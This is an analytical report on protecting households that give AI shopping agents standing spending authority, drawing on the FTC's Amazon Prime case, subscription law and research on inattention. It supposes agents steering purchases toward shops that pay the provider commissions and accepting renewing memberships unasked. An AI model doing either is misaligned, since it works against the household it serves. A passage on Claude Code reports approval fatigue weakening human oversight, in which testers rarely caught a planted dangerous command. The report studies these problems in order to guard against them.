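Amazon's researchers had been studying mistaken Prime sign-ups since 2016. In 2018 they tested a clearer page, with "Start your 30-day FREE trial" on the orange button, a plain "No thanks" link, and the price outside the small print. Fewer people joined, and the Prime department ended the project.

Two departments disagreed over what to do. Amazon judged the design researchers partly by how many customer frustrations they eliminated, and the Prime department by its number of members. At a meeting in September 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The next year a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, settled the dispute by allowing improvements only "while not hurting signups".

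Amazon fixed several of the problems in September 2020. By November it was clear that the changes would make Prime miss its financial goals, and in December two executives decided to restore the old design permanently. The FTC began investigating in March 2021. Amazon then agreed to change its sign-up and cancellation processes, which the FTC attributes to pressure from US and European regulators.

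This is unusually direct evidence for the fifth proposal. Amazon staff understood the problem, designed a solution and argued for it, but they lost the argument because the solution reduced revenue. This also suggests that a duty only to study customer complaints wouldn't achieve much.

But the fall in sign-ups doesn't show how many people had joined by mistake, because a clearer price also puts off people who understood the offer but hadn't thought hard about the cost. Most of Amazon's own estimates are redacted in the public complaint. In Amazon's favor, several employees testified that only a small number of customers joined unintentionally, and the company had studies showing that people could find, understand and complete the cancellation process. The FTC replied with data showing that many people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. These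 people probably hadn't decided to keep Prime, though some may have forgotten about it.

### What the law required

The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. Under ROSCA, a company that sells online through a negative option must do three things:

- disclose all the important terms clearly before it obtains the customer's billing information
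- get the customer's express informed consent before charging them
- provide "simple mechanisms" to stop recurring charges.

Amazon argued that ROSCA didn't apply, because customers accept Prime's terms once, by clicking a button, and every later payment just carries out that agreement. Judge John Chun rejected this on 17 September 2025, reasoning that members could cancel at any time, so each renewal was in effect a new agreement they accepted by staying silent.

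Chun also ruled, without a trial, that Amazon had broken the first duty because it collected card details before showing Prime's terms. Amazon argued that it had asked for permission to *use* the card when it showed the terms. But ROSCA requires companies to disclose the terms before they *obtain* billing information, and Chun applied those words literally.

He left the other questions to a jury, including whether Iliad was "simple". He adopted Amazon's definition, "readily understood or performed", and found that reasonable jurors could disagree about whether Iliad met it. The standard gives companies a lot of leeway if lawyers can argue over whether six clicks and three rounds of confirmation are simple.

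The trial began on 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), and the FTC and Amazon settled three days later, before the jury reached a decision.

### What Amazon agreed to

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected, and called the penalty the largest ever for breaking one of its rules. Amazon neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, quotes the company's statement that it and its executives "have always followed the law".

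The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) provides automatic refunds of fees, up to $51, to people who joined Prime through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. People who used up to ten benefits can file a claim. Any money left over goes back to Amazon.

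The FTC described this as full relief, but $51 covers less than four months at $14.99. Someone who paid monthly for a year without noticing lost about $180. The whole settlement equals about five weeks of Prime subscription fees, so it's unclear whether Amazon paid more than it had earned from unwanted memberships.

The order also sets rules for the design of Amazon's pages. The sign-up button must mention Prime, and the decline button can't include a phrase such as "I don't want free shipping". Every sign-up page must show the price and state that the membership renews. Cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and people must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. The order doesn't ban retention offers, such as a discount for staying. The law firm Proskauer expects the order's terms to shape Amazon's operations for the next decade.

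### Uber and Adobe

The FTC sued Uber in April 2025 over Uber One, a membership that offers discounts on rides and deliveries. The agency alleges that Uber signed some people up without their consent and that canceling could take up to 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber denies this and says most people can now cancel in the app in 20 seconds or less. In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined the case, which Uber has continued to fight.

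The US government sued Adobe in June 2024, after a referral from the FTC, over the cancellation fee on a plan that customers paid for monthly but that committed them for a year. Customers who left early owed half of the remaining payments, so leaving a $60-a-month plan after four months cost $240. The government alleged that Adobe hid this fee in small print and behind icons. A judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and the Amazon court later cited that ruling in deciding that ROSCA covered Prime. Adobe settled in March 2026 for $75 million, plus $75 million in free services for customers.

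An agent provider could combine these methods, for example by offering a low monthly price for a year's commitment and charging the household a fee if it switched the agent off early. The fee may be fair, since a long commitment can justify a lower price. But it makes revocation expensive, so the household should see it on the same screen as the price.

### One password, many charges

Three older FTC cases involve something closer to an agent's authority. They concern in-app purchases, such as extra coins in a children's game, and the problem in each was the scope of the customer's permission.

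After a parent entered a password to approve one purchase, Apple let a child buy anything else for 15 minutes without entering it again. Apple didn't explain this on the password screen. Some items cost $99.99, and one parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600. In January 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million.

Google at first required no password for purchases. It added one in 2012, but entering it once allowed further purchases for 30 minutes without it. Google agreed to refund at least $19 million.

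In November 2011, Amazon also launched in-app purchases without a password. An employee warned the next month that the situation was close to "house on fire". From March 2012, Amazon required a password for any single purchase above $20, which still let a child make unlimited purchases of $19.99. An agent can likewise get around a limit on single payments by splitting orders. A court ruled against Amazon in 2016, and the company later offered refunds for up to $70 million of charges.

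The FTC argued that charging people without their express informed consent is an unfair practice, whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone. A password showed that the parent was present and had agreed to something, but the companies treated it as granting a much broader permission than the parent had seen. An agent provider could make the same mistake by treating a fingerprint given for one $46 grocery order as approval for future orders from the same shop.

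Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, dissented in the Apple case. He argued that the problem affected a tiny share of Apple's customers, while many others benefited from not having to retype their passwords. Wright had a point about convenience, and standing spending authority exists for much the same reason. But Apple could have kept the 15-minute window and told parents about it, so that they could wait before handing over the phone.

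### The rules on exit

In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule to make the law on cancelling more specific than ROSCA's requirement of "simple mechanisms". The rule would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, and to offer it through the same medium. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to apply.

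Bode (2026), in *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*, blames the court's political make-up for the ruling against the FTC's click-to-cancel rule. The court's stated reason was procedural. When a rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the FTC has to publish an early analysis of the rule's costs and the alternatives. The FTC skipped this step because it estimated a smaller effect. An administrative law judge then found that the estimate was too low, but the FTC went ahead without the analysis. The court didn't decide that click-to-cancel was a bad idea or that the FTC could never require it.

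In March 2026 the FTC restarted the process by seeking public comment on a possible new rule. It has also continued to bring cases under ROSCA. Andrew Ferguson voted against the click-to-cancel rule as a commissioner, but as chairman he announced the Amazon settlement less than three months after the court struck down the rule. Proskauer thinks the Amazon order achieves many of the rule's aims. But the order binds only Amazon, and a new FTC rule on subscriptions would replace its design terms.

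Other governments have written more detailed rules. New York City adopted its own in July 2026, according to Bode. The table compares the federal rules with those in California, the UK and the EU.

| Rule | How people can leave | Reminders | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROSCA (US) | By a "simple" mechanism | None required | In force since 2010 |
| FTC click-to-cancel rule (US) | As easily as they joined, through the same medium | None required | Struck down in July 2025 |
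| California's automatic renewal law | Online if they joined online | Once a year | Stricter version in force since July 2025 |
| UK subscription regime | With a single message, and online if they joined online | Before a free trial ends, then usually every six months | Not yet in force |
| EU withdrawal function | With an online button during the withdrawal period, normally 14 days | None required | In force since 19 June 2026 |

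California also requires businesses to keep proof of each customer's consent for at least three years, or for one year after the contract ends if that is longer. If a company sends goods under an automatically renewing contract without the customer's consent, the customer can keep them as a gift. This rule could help a household whose agent has signed it up for monthly cat food deliveries, but only if the agent's acceptance doesn't count as the household's consent.

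The UK rules are part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. They would also give people a new 14-day right to cancel when a free trial becomes a paid subscription or a yearly contract renews. The government first planned to start them in spring 2026, then delayed them to autumn 2026 at the earliest. Spring 2027 now looks more likely.

The EU's withdrawal function covers most online purchases that the customer has a legal right to withdraw from, not only subscriptions, so an EU household could probably use it to return unopened cat food. The seller has to label the withdrawal button clearly, let the customer confirm with a second click, and send an acknowledgement with the date and time. But the button doesn't help someone who wants to leave a subscription in its sixth month, because the withdrawal period has ended by then.

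Reminders would probably help most with forgotten agents. Making an agent easy to switch off only helps people who want to switch it off, and a household that has forgotten about its agent won't try. A useful reminder would include what the agent had spent since the last reminder and a link to switch it off.

### What sellers say

Sellers complain about the cost of compliance. The judge who rejected the FTC's estimate used a figure of 106,000 businesses with negative options. If each paid for 23 hours of work by lawyers and web developers, even at the lowest likely rates, the total would exceed $100 million. That was enough to defeat the rule, but $100 million is less than $950 per business, or what 63 customers pay in one month at $15 each. A small firm with an old billing system might spend much more. Most companies would probably lose more money from customers finding it easier to leave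 than they would spend on compliance.

Retention offers are easier to defend. A member who is leaving Prime because of the price might be glad to hear about a student discount, and Iliad's second page offered one. The FTC's first draft of its rule would have required companies to ask before presenting such offers, but the agency dropped this requirement after businesses objected. California's sensible compromise lets a company make an offer online if it displays a prominent cancel button at the same time, so the customer can read the offer or ignore it.

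Sellers also worry about accidental cancellations. The US cable industry argued that customers might drop one part of a bundle without realising how this would affect the rest. A single confirmation page prevents most such mistakes. Cancelling by accident also usually does less harm than failing to cancel, since someone who leaves Prime by accident will notice when delivery is no longer free and can rejoin in a click or two, while someone who fails to leave may pay for months without noticing.

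Insurance is an exception, because a lapsed policy may leave someone uncovered when their house floods. A household could switch off its agent without remembering that the agent pays the home insurance, and the next premium wouldn't go out. When a user revokes an agent's authority, the provider should therefore stop the agent first and then list any upcoming bills, so that the list doesn't delay the revocation.

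### Leaving the agent and leaving what it signed up for

Suppose the household's agent is about to place a $46 order when the shop offers free delivery, worth $5.99, with a 30-day trial of its membership. The agent is supposed to save money, so it accepts. The trial costs nothing, so it passes every spending limit. A month later the shop starts charging $14.99, which is also within the household's $50 limit.

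If the household switches off the agent in March, the membership continues because the contract is with the shop. The household has to cancel with both the agent provider and the shop, and it may not know the membership exists.

Leaving a provider should be simple, but it could mean either cancelling the household's paid plan for its agent or withdrawing the agent's permission to spend. A user who clicks "Cancel plan" would reasonably assume that the agent can't buy anything else, so cancelling the plan should also end the agent's authority to spend. A button labelled "Disconnect agent" should also remove the card on file, and one labelled "End Membership" should end the membership without leading to three more pages.

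ROSCA would apply to an automatically renewing monthly fee for the agent. It probably doesn't apply to ordinary purchases such as groceries, because the agent places each order and the shop doesn't treat silence as acceptance. The agent's provider treats the household's silence as permission to keep shopping, but ROSCA regulates the sale of goods and services, not that permission. Lawmakers would have to extend the law to require a simple way to revoke standing spending authority.

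The shop's membership is a negative option, so ROSCA applies, but it's unclear how. The shop must get the consumer's express informed consent, but only the agent saw the terms. The shop would argue that the household had authorised the agent to accept offers. The household could reply that a limit on spending isn't consent to a subscription. Judge Chun's ruling on timing may also be a problem for shops that already hold a customer's card when an agent accepts a trial, because he treated saved card details as information that Amazon had obtained too early.

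The household could avoid much of this with one scope limit requiring the agent to ask before accepting anything that renews. AP2 has no standard limit for this, so for now the household would have to rely on the agent to follow the instruction.

Agents could also make it easier to cancel subscriptions. An agent can click through page after page of offers to stay, and it can keep a list of every subscription it has opened. Before shutting down, it could show the household the list and offer to cancel them all. This works only if sellers allow agents on their sites, and Amazon blocks outside agents. A same-medium rule for agents would fix part of the problem by requiring any shop that accepts sign-ups from agents to accept cancellations from them too.

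### A duty of loyalty

The agent provider, like the shop, may not want to cancel a household's membership. If the shop pays the provider a commission for each month the household stays, the provider loses money by helping the household leave.

Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty for agent providers that profit when spending continues. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change. Once a provider earns money from sellers, through fees, paid placement or advertising, its agent has a conflict of interest that the user can't see. Wagman notes that financial regulators dealt with a similar conflict among brokers and advisers by requiring them to disclose it and act in the client's best interest. Agent providers would need enforceable standards on whose interests the agent serves and how it discloses payments from sellers, and an independent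 party would need to be able to check that the agent followed the user's mandate.

Suppose one supermarket pays the provider 5% of each order and another pays nothing. If the agent spends the household's full $400 a month at the first, the provider earns $20 a month, or $240 a year. The household might pay slightly more for its groceries. The signed mandate would not prevent this, because both shops are on the approved list and every order would be within the limits.

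Disclosure alone would be a weak remedy. To the extent that a "sponsored" label works, it works because a person sees it while choosing, and with standing authority nobody is looking when the agent chooses. The provider could instead disclose its commissions when the household grants the authority and again in each reminder, which would also state how much the provider has earned from the household's purchases.

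One objection is that commissions pay for free services. A household that can't afford a subscription may be better off with a slightly biased agent than with none. This is a reasonable argument for allowing commissions that don't vary between sellers. A provider that earns 2% wherever the agent shops has no reason to favour one shop, though it would still earn more when the household spends more.

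Another objection is that some agents obviously work for the seller. Shoppers don't expect Walmart's own assistant to recommend a cheaper rival, and requiring it to would be absurd. The duty should apply to agents that companies present as acting for the user, and a shop's own assistant should make clear that it works for the shop.

In 2019, Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC when it sued Amazon, and the legal scholar David Pozen criticised a similar proposal for social media companies. They argued that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on working against them, and that its directors also have duties to shareholders. The Prime case supports this, since Amazon's researchers knew what would be best for customers but failed to persuade the company. A general promise of loyalty might have changed little. A ban on earning commission from a subscription after the user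 has asked to leave it would be narrower, but much harder to argue around.

Providers would also object that "loyalty" is too vague to follow. An agent could be acting in the household's interest whether it buys the cheaper dog food or the better dog food.

Regulators could test agents for bias instead of judging individual purchases. An auditor could give an agent the same shopping list 1,000 times with one supermarket paying the commission, then 1,000 times with its rival paying. If the agent chose the first supermarket 700 times when that supermarket paid and 450 times when its rival did, with prices and stock unchanged, the commission would be the likely reason. A regulator could fine the provider on that evidence, but the household still couldn't prove that a commission had influenced any particular $46 order.

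## Do people notice continuing charges and act on them?

All five proposals require some attention from users, whether to approval requests, signed limits, bank statements or reminders. Inattention means failing to see or act on a charge, notice or setting that one would care about if one looked. It is hard to measure because bank statements look the same whether people have forgotten about a charge, intend to cancel but keep putting it off, or are happy to keep paying.

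There is little data yet on people who forget about AI agents, so the best evidence comes from subscriptions, gyms, pensions and household bills.

### When the bank sends a new card

When a bank replaces a card, the subscriber typically has to give the seller the new details or lose the subscription. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used this in *Selling Subscriptions* to find out how many people would stay if staying took some effort.

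The study used payment card network records from 2017 to 2021 to examine ten large US subscription services. The final sample had about 635,000 subscriptions, all paid with cards that the bank replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after signup. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement.

Spending on the replaced cards soon recovered almost fully, and spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely, so most people hadn't switched cards, though some might just have moved the subscription to another one.

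Einav and colleagues then estimated that an average of 18% of subscribers actively decide each month whether to stay, with the ten services ranging from 4.5% to 50%. They calculated that inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average. At one service, subscriptions lasted 14.2 months on average, but would have lasted 3.9 months if subscribers had reconsidered every month.

A second model fits the data almost as well. It assumes that subscribers think about the subscription every month but find cancelling a hassle, and its estimate of the extra revenue is 120%. The data aren't enough to determine which model is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, partly because earlier research suggests it does. They also cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

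In *Discussion*, a set of slides commenting on the study, Strulov-Shlain points out that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps people who have forgotten, while a simpler cancellation page helps those who find cancelling a chore. Hassle can also make people leave services they like. Someone who mildly enjoys a streaming service might let it lapse because their new card is in another room, so not everyone who left when their card was replaced had been paying unwillingly.

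Replacing a card may not interrupt an agent's spending, because some payment tokens, like India's e-mandates, can keep working afterward. Forgetful households would then lose one of the few occasions when they have to think about their agent.

### A newspaper's trial offers

The card study covers only people who had subscribed. It leaves out anyone who chose not to subscribe because the subscription would renew automatically, so it can't show how many people foresee their own inattention.

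Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, ran an experiment on newspaper readers before they subscribed. Between May and August 2018, about 1.39 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper saw one of eight trial offers, chosen at random. The trial lasted two or four weeks, cost nothing or €0.99, and then either renewed or ended automatically. After the trial, everyone faced the same prices, €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. The researchers followed the readers for about 20 months.

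Readers who saw an automatically renewing offer were 35% less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period. Many of them evidently suspected they would forget to cancel.

Those who did accept often stayed subscribed too long. In the first few months after the trial, readers in the automatic renewal groups had a subscription on 20% to 38% more days. This difference disappeared after about a year, and over the whole period 23% fewer people in those groups ever subscribed.

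The newspaper's website records help show whether people wanted what they were paying for. More than half of the people who stayed subscribed through automatic renewal didn't visit the site at all in the two weeks after the trial. As a group, they read 62% fewer pages than people who actively chose to renew. Miller and colleagues estimate that someone with an unwanted subscription had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel it. The remaining 15% chance of cancelling is close to the 18% in the card study, even though the two studies used different methods in different countries.

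They also estimate that 46% of readers were prone to this, and that about 92% of those readers knew it. The remaining 8% wrongly expected to cancel on time. These people, whom automatic renewal would hurt, were up to five times as common among those who accepted it as among readers in general.

The experiment involved only one newspaper, and fewer than one reader in 200 subscribed. Readers had to phone, write, email or use a contact page to cancel, so hassle rather than forgetting probably accounts for some of the 85%. The main analysis also excludes one of the eight groups, because a technical error let its readers start a trial without entering payment details.

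If users are as wary of agents as these readers were of renewals, a provider might attract more users by offering an end date. Miller and colleagues suggest that companies that credibly promise easy cancellation and timely reminders might end up with more customers and more revenue. Their figures support the claim about customers better than the claim about revenue. The newspaper's total revenue per reader was about 2.5 cents higher with automatic renewal throughout, so a manager with a target to meet this year would still choose it, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16.

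### Gym members and pension savers

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses a record of every visit by 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England, data that subscription researchers often lack. Some members had a monthly contract that renewed until they cancelled, and others had an annual contract that expired unless they renewed it.

In DellaVigna and Malmendier's study of gym memberships, monthly members paid more for the freedom to leave at any time, but they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months. Monthly members who paid the full monthly price but no joining fee waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit to cancel, at a cost of $187. One in five waited at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that someone who sensibly weighed the effort of cancelling would delay by no more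 than about ten days.

Forgetting could explain the delay, but not why people expected to exercise so much. In a separate survey, 48 people predicted they would visit a gym 9.5 times a month, while the clubs' members averaged 4.17 visits. People who overestimate how often they'll exercise may also overestimate how soon they'll cancel, so overconfidence could explain both results. The survey is weak evidence, though, because it was small and its respondents were Californians who didn't belong to these clubs. Pressure from the clubs' salespeople could also explain most of the findings.

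In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large US company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension savings plan in 1998. Of those employees, 86% participated, compared with 49% of people hired in the year before the change. About three in five of the new participants kept both the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund, a combination hardly anyone had chosen before.

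Keeping the default probably helped many of these employees, since they saved more than they would have otherwise. Some may also have kept it because they took it as the company's advice, rather than through inattention. But the study suggests that most users would keep whatever monthly cap and end date an agent provider filled in. The household's $400 limit might then reflect what the provider thought people would accept rather than what the household spends on groceries.

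### Bills that people don't open

Automatic payment can also make people spend more on things they do want. Sexton's *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (2015) examined billing records from a South Carolina electricity company. Households that signed up for automatic payment used 4.0% more electricity as a result, and businesses used up to 8.1% more. Low-income customers who joined a scheme that evened out their monthly bills used 6.7% more. Sexton's explanation, reported by the university news service Duke Today (2015), is that people who can pay a bill without viewing it become less aware of the cost.

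If the same thing happened to a household that spends $400 a month through its agent, the household would spend an extra $16 a month. Each order would look normal and be within the limits. But customers choose when to sign up for automatic payment, so the payment method may not have caused all of the increase. Groceries may also work differently, since the agent could use the time it saves the household to look for lower prices.

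### Texts that people act on

The best evidence that reminders work comes from trials at large UK banks, which automatically enrolled customers in text alerts warning them when they were about to pay overdraft charges. *Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that these "just-in-time" texts reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17% to 19%, and charges for arranged overdrafts by 4% to 8%. Across the market, this would save customers £170 million to £240 million a year.

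Texts that gave an earlier warning had no statistically significant extra benefit, although the researchers couldn't rule out a worthwhile one. Perhaps people who hear about a problem several days ahead put it off and then forget. For an agent, this favours sending a message shortly before the order, while the household can still cancel it, over sending one long before.

Automatic enrolment mattered because only 3% to 8% of customers had signed up for any alerts by early 2015. An agent provider that offers reminders as an optional setting will probably reach few of the people who need them, since someone who forgets about their agent is also unlikely to look through its settings.

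Alerts help some people much more than others. In an earlier paper also called *Sending Out an SMS*, Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues used data on 1.5 million customers of six banks. The alerts helped people who rarely paid charges avoid up to half of them, while heavy users still paid most of theirs. Some heavy users may have read every text but had no money to move.

In a survey for another trial, Adams, Grubb and colleagues found that customers didn't consider overdraft alerts distracting or annoying, and even those who opted out supported them. But most people rarely get an overdraft alert. A household that got a text about every $46 order might soon stop reading the messages.

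### Which studies can tell forgetting from satisfaction

Researchers can identify satisfied customers by requiring people to act to stay subscribed, or by checking whether they use what they pay for. It is harder to distinguish people who have forgotten a charge from those who are putting off cancelling. A reminder that doesn't make cancelling easier should mainly help people who have forgotten, although it may also prompt some procrastinators to act.

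| Evidence | Can it identify satisfied customers? | Can it tell forgetting from procrastination? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card replacement | Mostly, because people must act to stay | No |
| Newspaper trials | Yes, through random offers and website visits | No, though inattention fits the results best |
| Gym contracts | Mostly, through records of visits | Partly, through the survey of expected visits |
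| Pension defaults | No, because some employees may have liked the default | No |
| Automatic bill payment | No, because it measures electricity use, not whether people want to stop | No |
| Overdraft texts | Partly, because people who act on a text wanted to avoid the charge | Partly, because a text informs people without making it easier to act |

Groceries differ from most of these examples because they are physically delivered. A household that gets cat food every month will probably notice the continuing charge sooner than one that pays for a newspaper it doesn't read. The subscription studies are a better guide to purchases that don't deliver a physical product, such as the $14.99 shop membership that an agent accepted to save on delivery.

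### Approving by reflex

Approval requests also depend on people's attention, and people were clicking through such requests long before AI agents existed. In a 2012 study of Android users, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app.

A year later, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users about a third. In both browsers, people clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. People evidently don't dismiss every warning, and a warning's design probably matters a lot.

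The best recent data on AI agents comes from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that users were approving 93% of requests earlier in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August.

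Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. A plan describes the whole task, so it may be easier to disagree with than one command among many.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

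An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was explaining why it would let the automated check replace most approvals. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may look harder when their own files or money are at risk. A line of code is harder to judge than "cat food, $48", but the commands were clearly dangerous, while cat food looks harmless unless the reader remembers that the household has a dog. An automated check would also need to know about the dog. It isn't yet clear whether the fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet makes people look more carefully or whether they come to do it by reflex too.

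Many users eventually turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used a mode that skips permission requests. A household that starts by approving every order could likewise gradually give an agent standing authority to spend without ever choosing a monthly limit.

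### What an expiry date is worth

A simple model shows how much an expiry date could save people who forget what they are paying for.

Suppose an agent has signed the household up for something unwanted that costs $20 a month. After each charge, the household has a 5% chance of noticing it. The model assumes that:

- the chance is the same every month, however long the charge has been running
- once the household notices, it cancels immediately and the cancellation works
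- the household gets no refund and no benefit from what it paid for.

Let *c* be the monthly charge and *p* the chance of noticing. The household always pays the first charge. It pays the second only if it missed the first, which has probability 1 − *p*, and the third only if it missed both, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The expected number of charges is therefore

1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … = 1/*p*.

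With *p* = 0.05, this gives 20 charges and an expected cost of *c*/*p* = $400. About one in six households would still be paying after three years and would lose far more.

Now suppose the authority behind the charge expires after three months, and that nobody renews it without looking. The household can pay at most three charges, so the sum stops after three terms:

*A* = *c*[1 − (1 − *p*)³]/*p* = $20 × 2.85 = **$57**.

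Some people will renew without looking, though. Let *r* be the share who do, and assume that everyone else looks properly and cancels. There is a probability of (1 − *p*)³, or about 86%, that the household still hasn't noticed the charge when the renewal request arrives. If it then renews by reflex, it starts another three months in exactly the same position. The expected cost *E* is therefore the cost of one three-month period plus the chance of starting again:

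*E* = *A* + *r*(1 − *p*)³*E*, so *E* = *A*/[1 − *r*(1 − *p*)³].

If 80% renew without looking, *E* more than triples, from $57 to about $182. Expiry still saves more than half of the original $400.

The chance of noticing matters just as much. The table uses three values based on the ten services that Einav and colleagues studied: 5% (close to the lowest), 18% (the average) and about 50% (the highest).

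| Monthly chance of noticing | No expiry | Three-month expiry, nobody renews blindly | Three-month expiry, 80% renew blindly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $400 | $57 | $182 |
| 18% | $111 | $50 | $89 |
| 50% | $40 | $35 | $39 |

So $400 is a bad case, not a typical one. Expiry helps a lot with charges that people rarely check and hardly at all with those they check every other month.

Nobody knows yet what share of users would renew an agent's authority without looking. If they were as careless as Anthropic's testers, 86% of whom approved the dangerous command, the $182 cost would rise to about $220. If they were as careless as the testers who had already seen 50 requests, it would rise to about $308. If everyone renewed without looking, it would be $400, the same as with no expiry date.

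People may approve frequent renewal requests without reading them, which is a reason not to make authority expire too often. A household with one agent and a three-month limit gets four renewal requests a year, which it might read. If every shop and subscription had its own monthly expiry, the household would soon be tapping "renew" automatically.

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the chance of noticing a charge stays constant. People may get used to a charge and become less likely to question it, in which case the $400 figure is too low. Or they may review all their spending once a year, which would limit the worst losses.

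### When expiry does harm

An expiry date also stops payments the user wants. If the user is in hospital and misses the renewal request, the agent stops buying food for the rest of the family and perhaps paying the home insurance.

Whether expiry is worth the risk depends on how much a missed payment costs. Suppose the household wants nine arrangements for each one it doesn't, and accidentally ignores 5% of the renewal requests for those nine. Without expiry, the unwanted charge would last 20 months on average. In that time, the nine wanted arrangements would come up for renewal about 60 times, resulting in three accidental lapses. Expiry saves $218 on the unwanted charge if 80% of users renew blindly, so it is worthwhile if an accidental lapse costs less than about $73. Running out of detergent costs much less than that, but a lapsed home insurance policy could cost a thousand times more.

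Payments for insurance, medicine and electricity could continue until the household cancels them, with regular reminders, while the agent's authority to buy anything else expires. Someone would have to decide what counts as essential, and every seller would want what it sells to be included. A short grace period would also help, as long as the agent used it only to repeat earlier purchases.

Einav and colleagues acknowledge that automatic renewal is convenient and doubt that requiring an active choice every month would be the best policy. They calculate that requiring a choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue companies get from inertia. They also suggest asking for renewal only when an account has been dormant for some time.

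Checking for dormant accounts would work well for a newspaper subscription nobody reads, but badly for an agent. An agent that the household has forgotten keeps searching and buying, so its account never looks dormant. The provider would have to check whether a person had recently opened the app, answered a message or changed an instruction. Even that check could interrupt service for a household that is happy with its agent and has no reason to open the app.

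**An agent could also catch forgotten charges.** Companies already sell services that find and cancel unwanted subscriptions. An agent with access to the household's statements could do this every month. In the model, an agent that raised the monthly chance of noticing from 5% to 35% would cut the expected cost from $400 to $57. That saves as much as a three-month expiry with no blind renewals, and it wouldn't interrupt the insurance.

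Probably the best objection to mandatory expiry is that an agent could flag unwanted charges, but this works less well when the agent caused them. An agent that buys cat food on the mistaken assumption that the household has a cat won't flag the purchase as unwanted. Its provider may also earn a commission on the charges the agent is supposed to question. The household's bank or an unrelated company would be better placed to check. The household would still have to read the warning, but a single message such as "nobody has opened this newspaper since March" is easier to act on than a page of transactions.

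### An experiment on agent mandates

The main unknowns are how often people notice what an agent with standing authority buys, how many renew that authority without looking, and how much harm results when it lapses by accident. An agent provider could measure all three in one experiment.

The newspaper study is a good template. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments, shows how the researchers varied three features of the offer at once, with two versions of each. For agents, the eight groups could come from these choices:

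1. The mandate expires after three months, or continues until the user revokes it.
2. The user gets a monthly text with the agent's spending, or no text.
3. The user can cut off the agent with one tap from its home screen, or has to find the option in the settings.

The provider should assign people to groups before they see the offer and keep those who decline it in the results. Otherwise the results would leave out anyone put off by open-ended authority, as the card study's did.

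The second and third choices would help separate the reasons for inaction. If the text alone makes more people cancel, many had probably forgotten. If the single tap alone leads more people to cancel, hassle was stopping them. If people open the text, tell researchers they want to cancel, and still haven't a month later, they are procrastinating. The researchers could identify satisfied users by asking a random sample whether they would grant the same authority again today.

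To find out how often people notice unwanted charges, the provider could plant one. Users would agree at the start that the agent might make a test purchase, which the provider would refund. If people in one group had a 5% chance of noticing the charge each month and people in another had a 10% chance, a three-month test with about 150 people per group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who know about the test would probably be more watchful than usual, so the true rates would be lower than the measured ones.

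The planted charge would also help measure how often people renew a mandate without checking it. When a mandate expires, half of the users could see a simple "Renew" button and the other half a list of recent purchases that includes the planted charge. Anyone who renews and leaves the charge in place either didn't look or didn't care, and the researchers could ask which. They should also record every wanted payment that lapsed and what it cost the user to fix. Studying these lapses would need thousands of people, since serious ones are rare.

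The experiment should run for about two years, because the newspaper's early gain in subscriptions took a year to disappear. If most people read the renewal request and few lose anything important, providers should make expiry the default. If 95% renew without looking, providers would do better to focus on well-timed texts and independent checks, because expiry would mostly just add an extra step.

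## Do spending limits hold when the agent errs or is misled?

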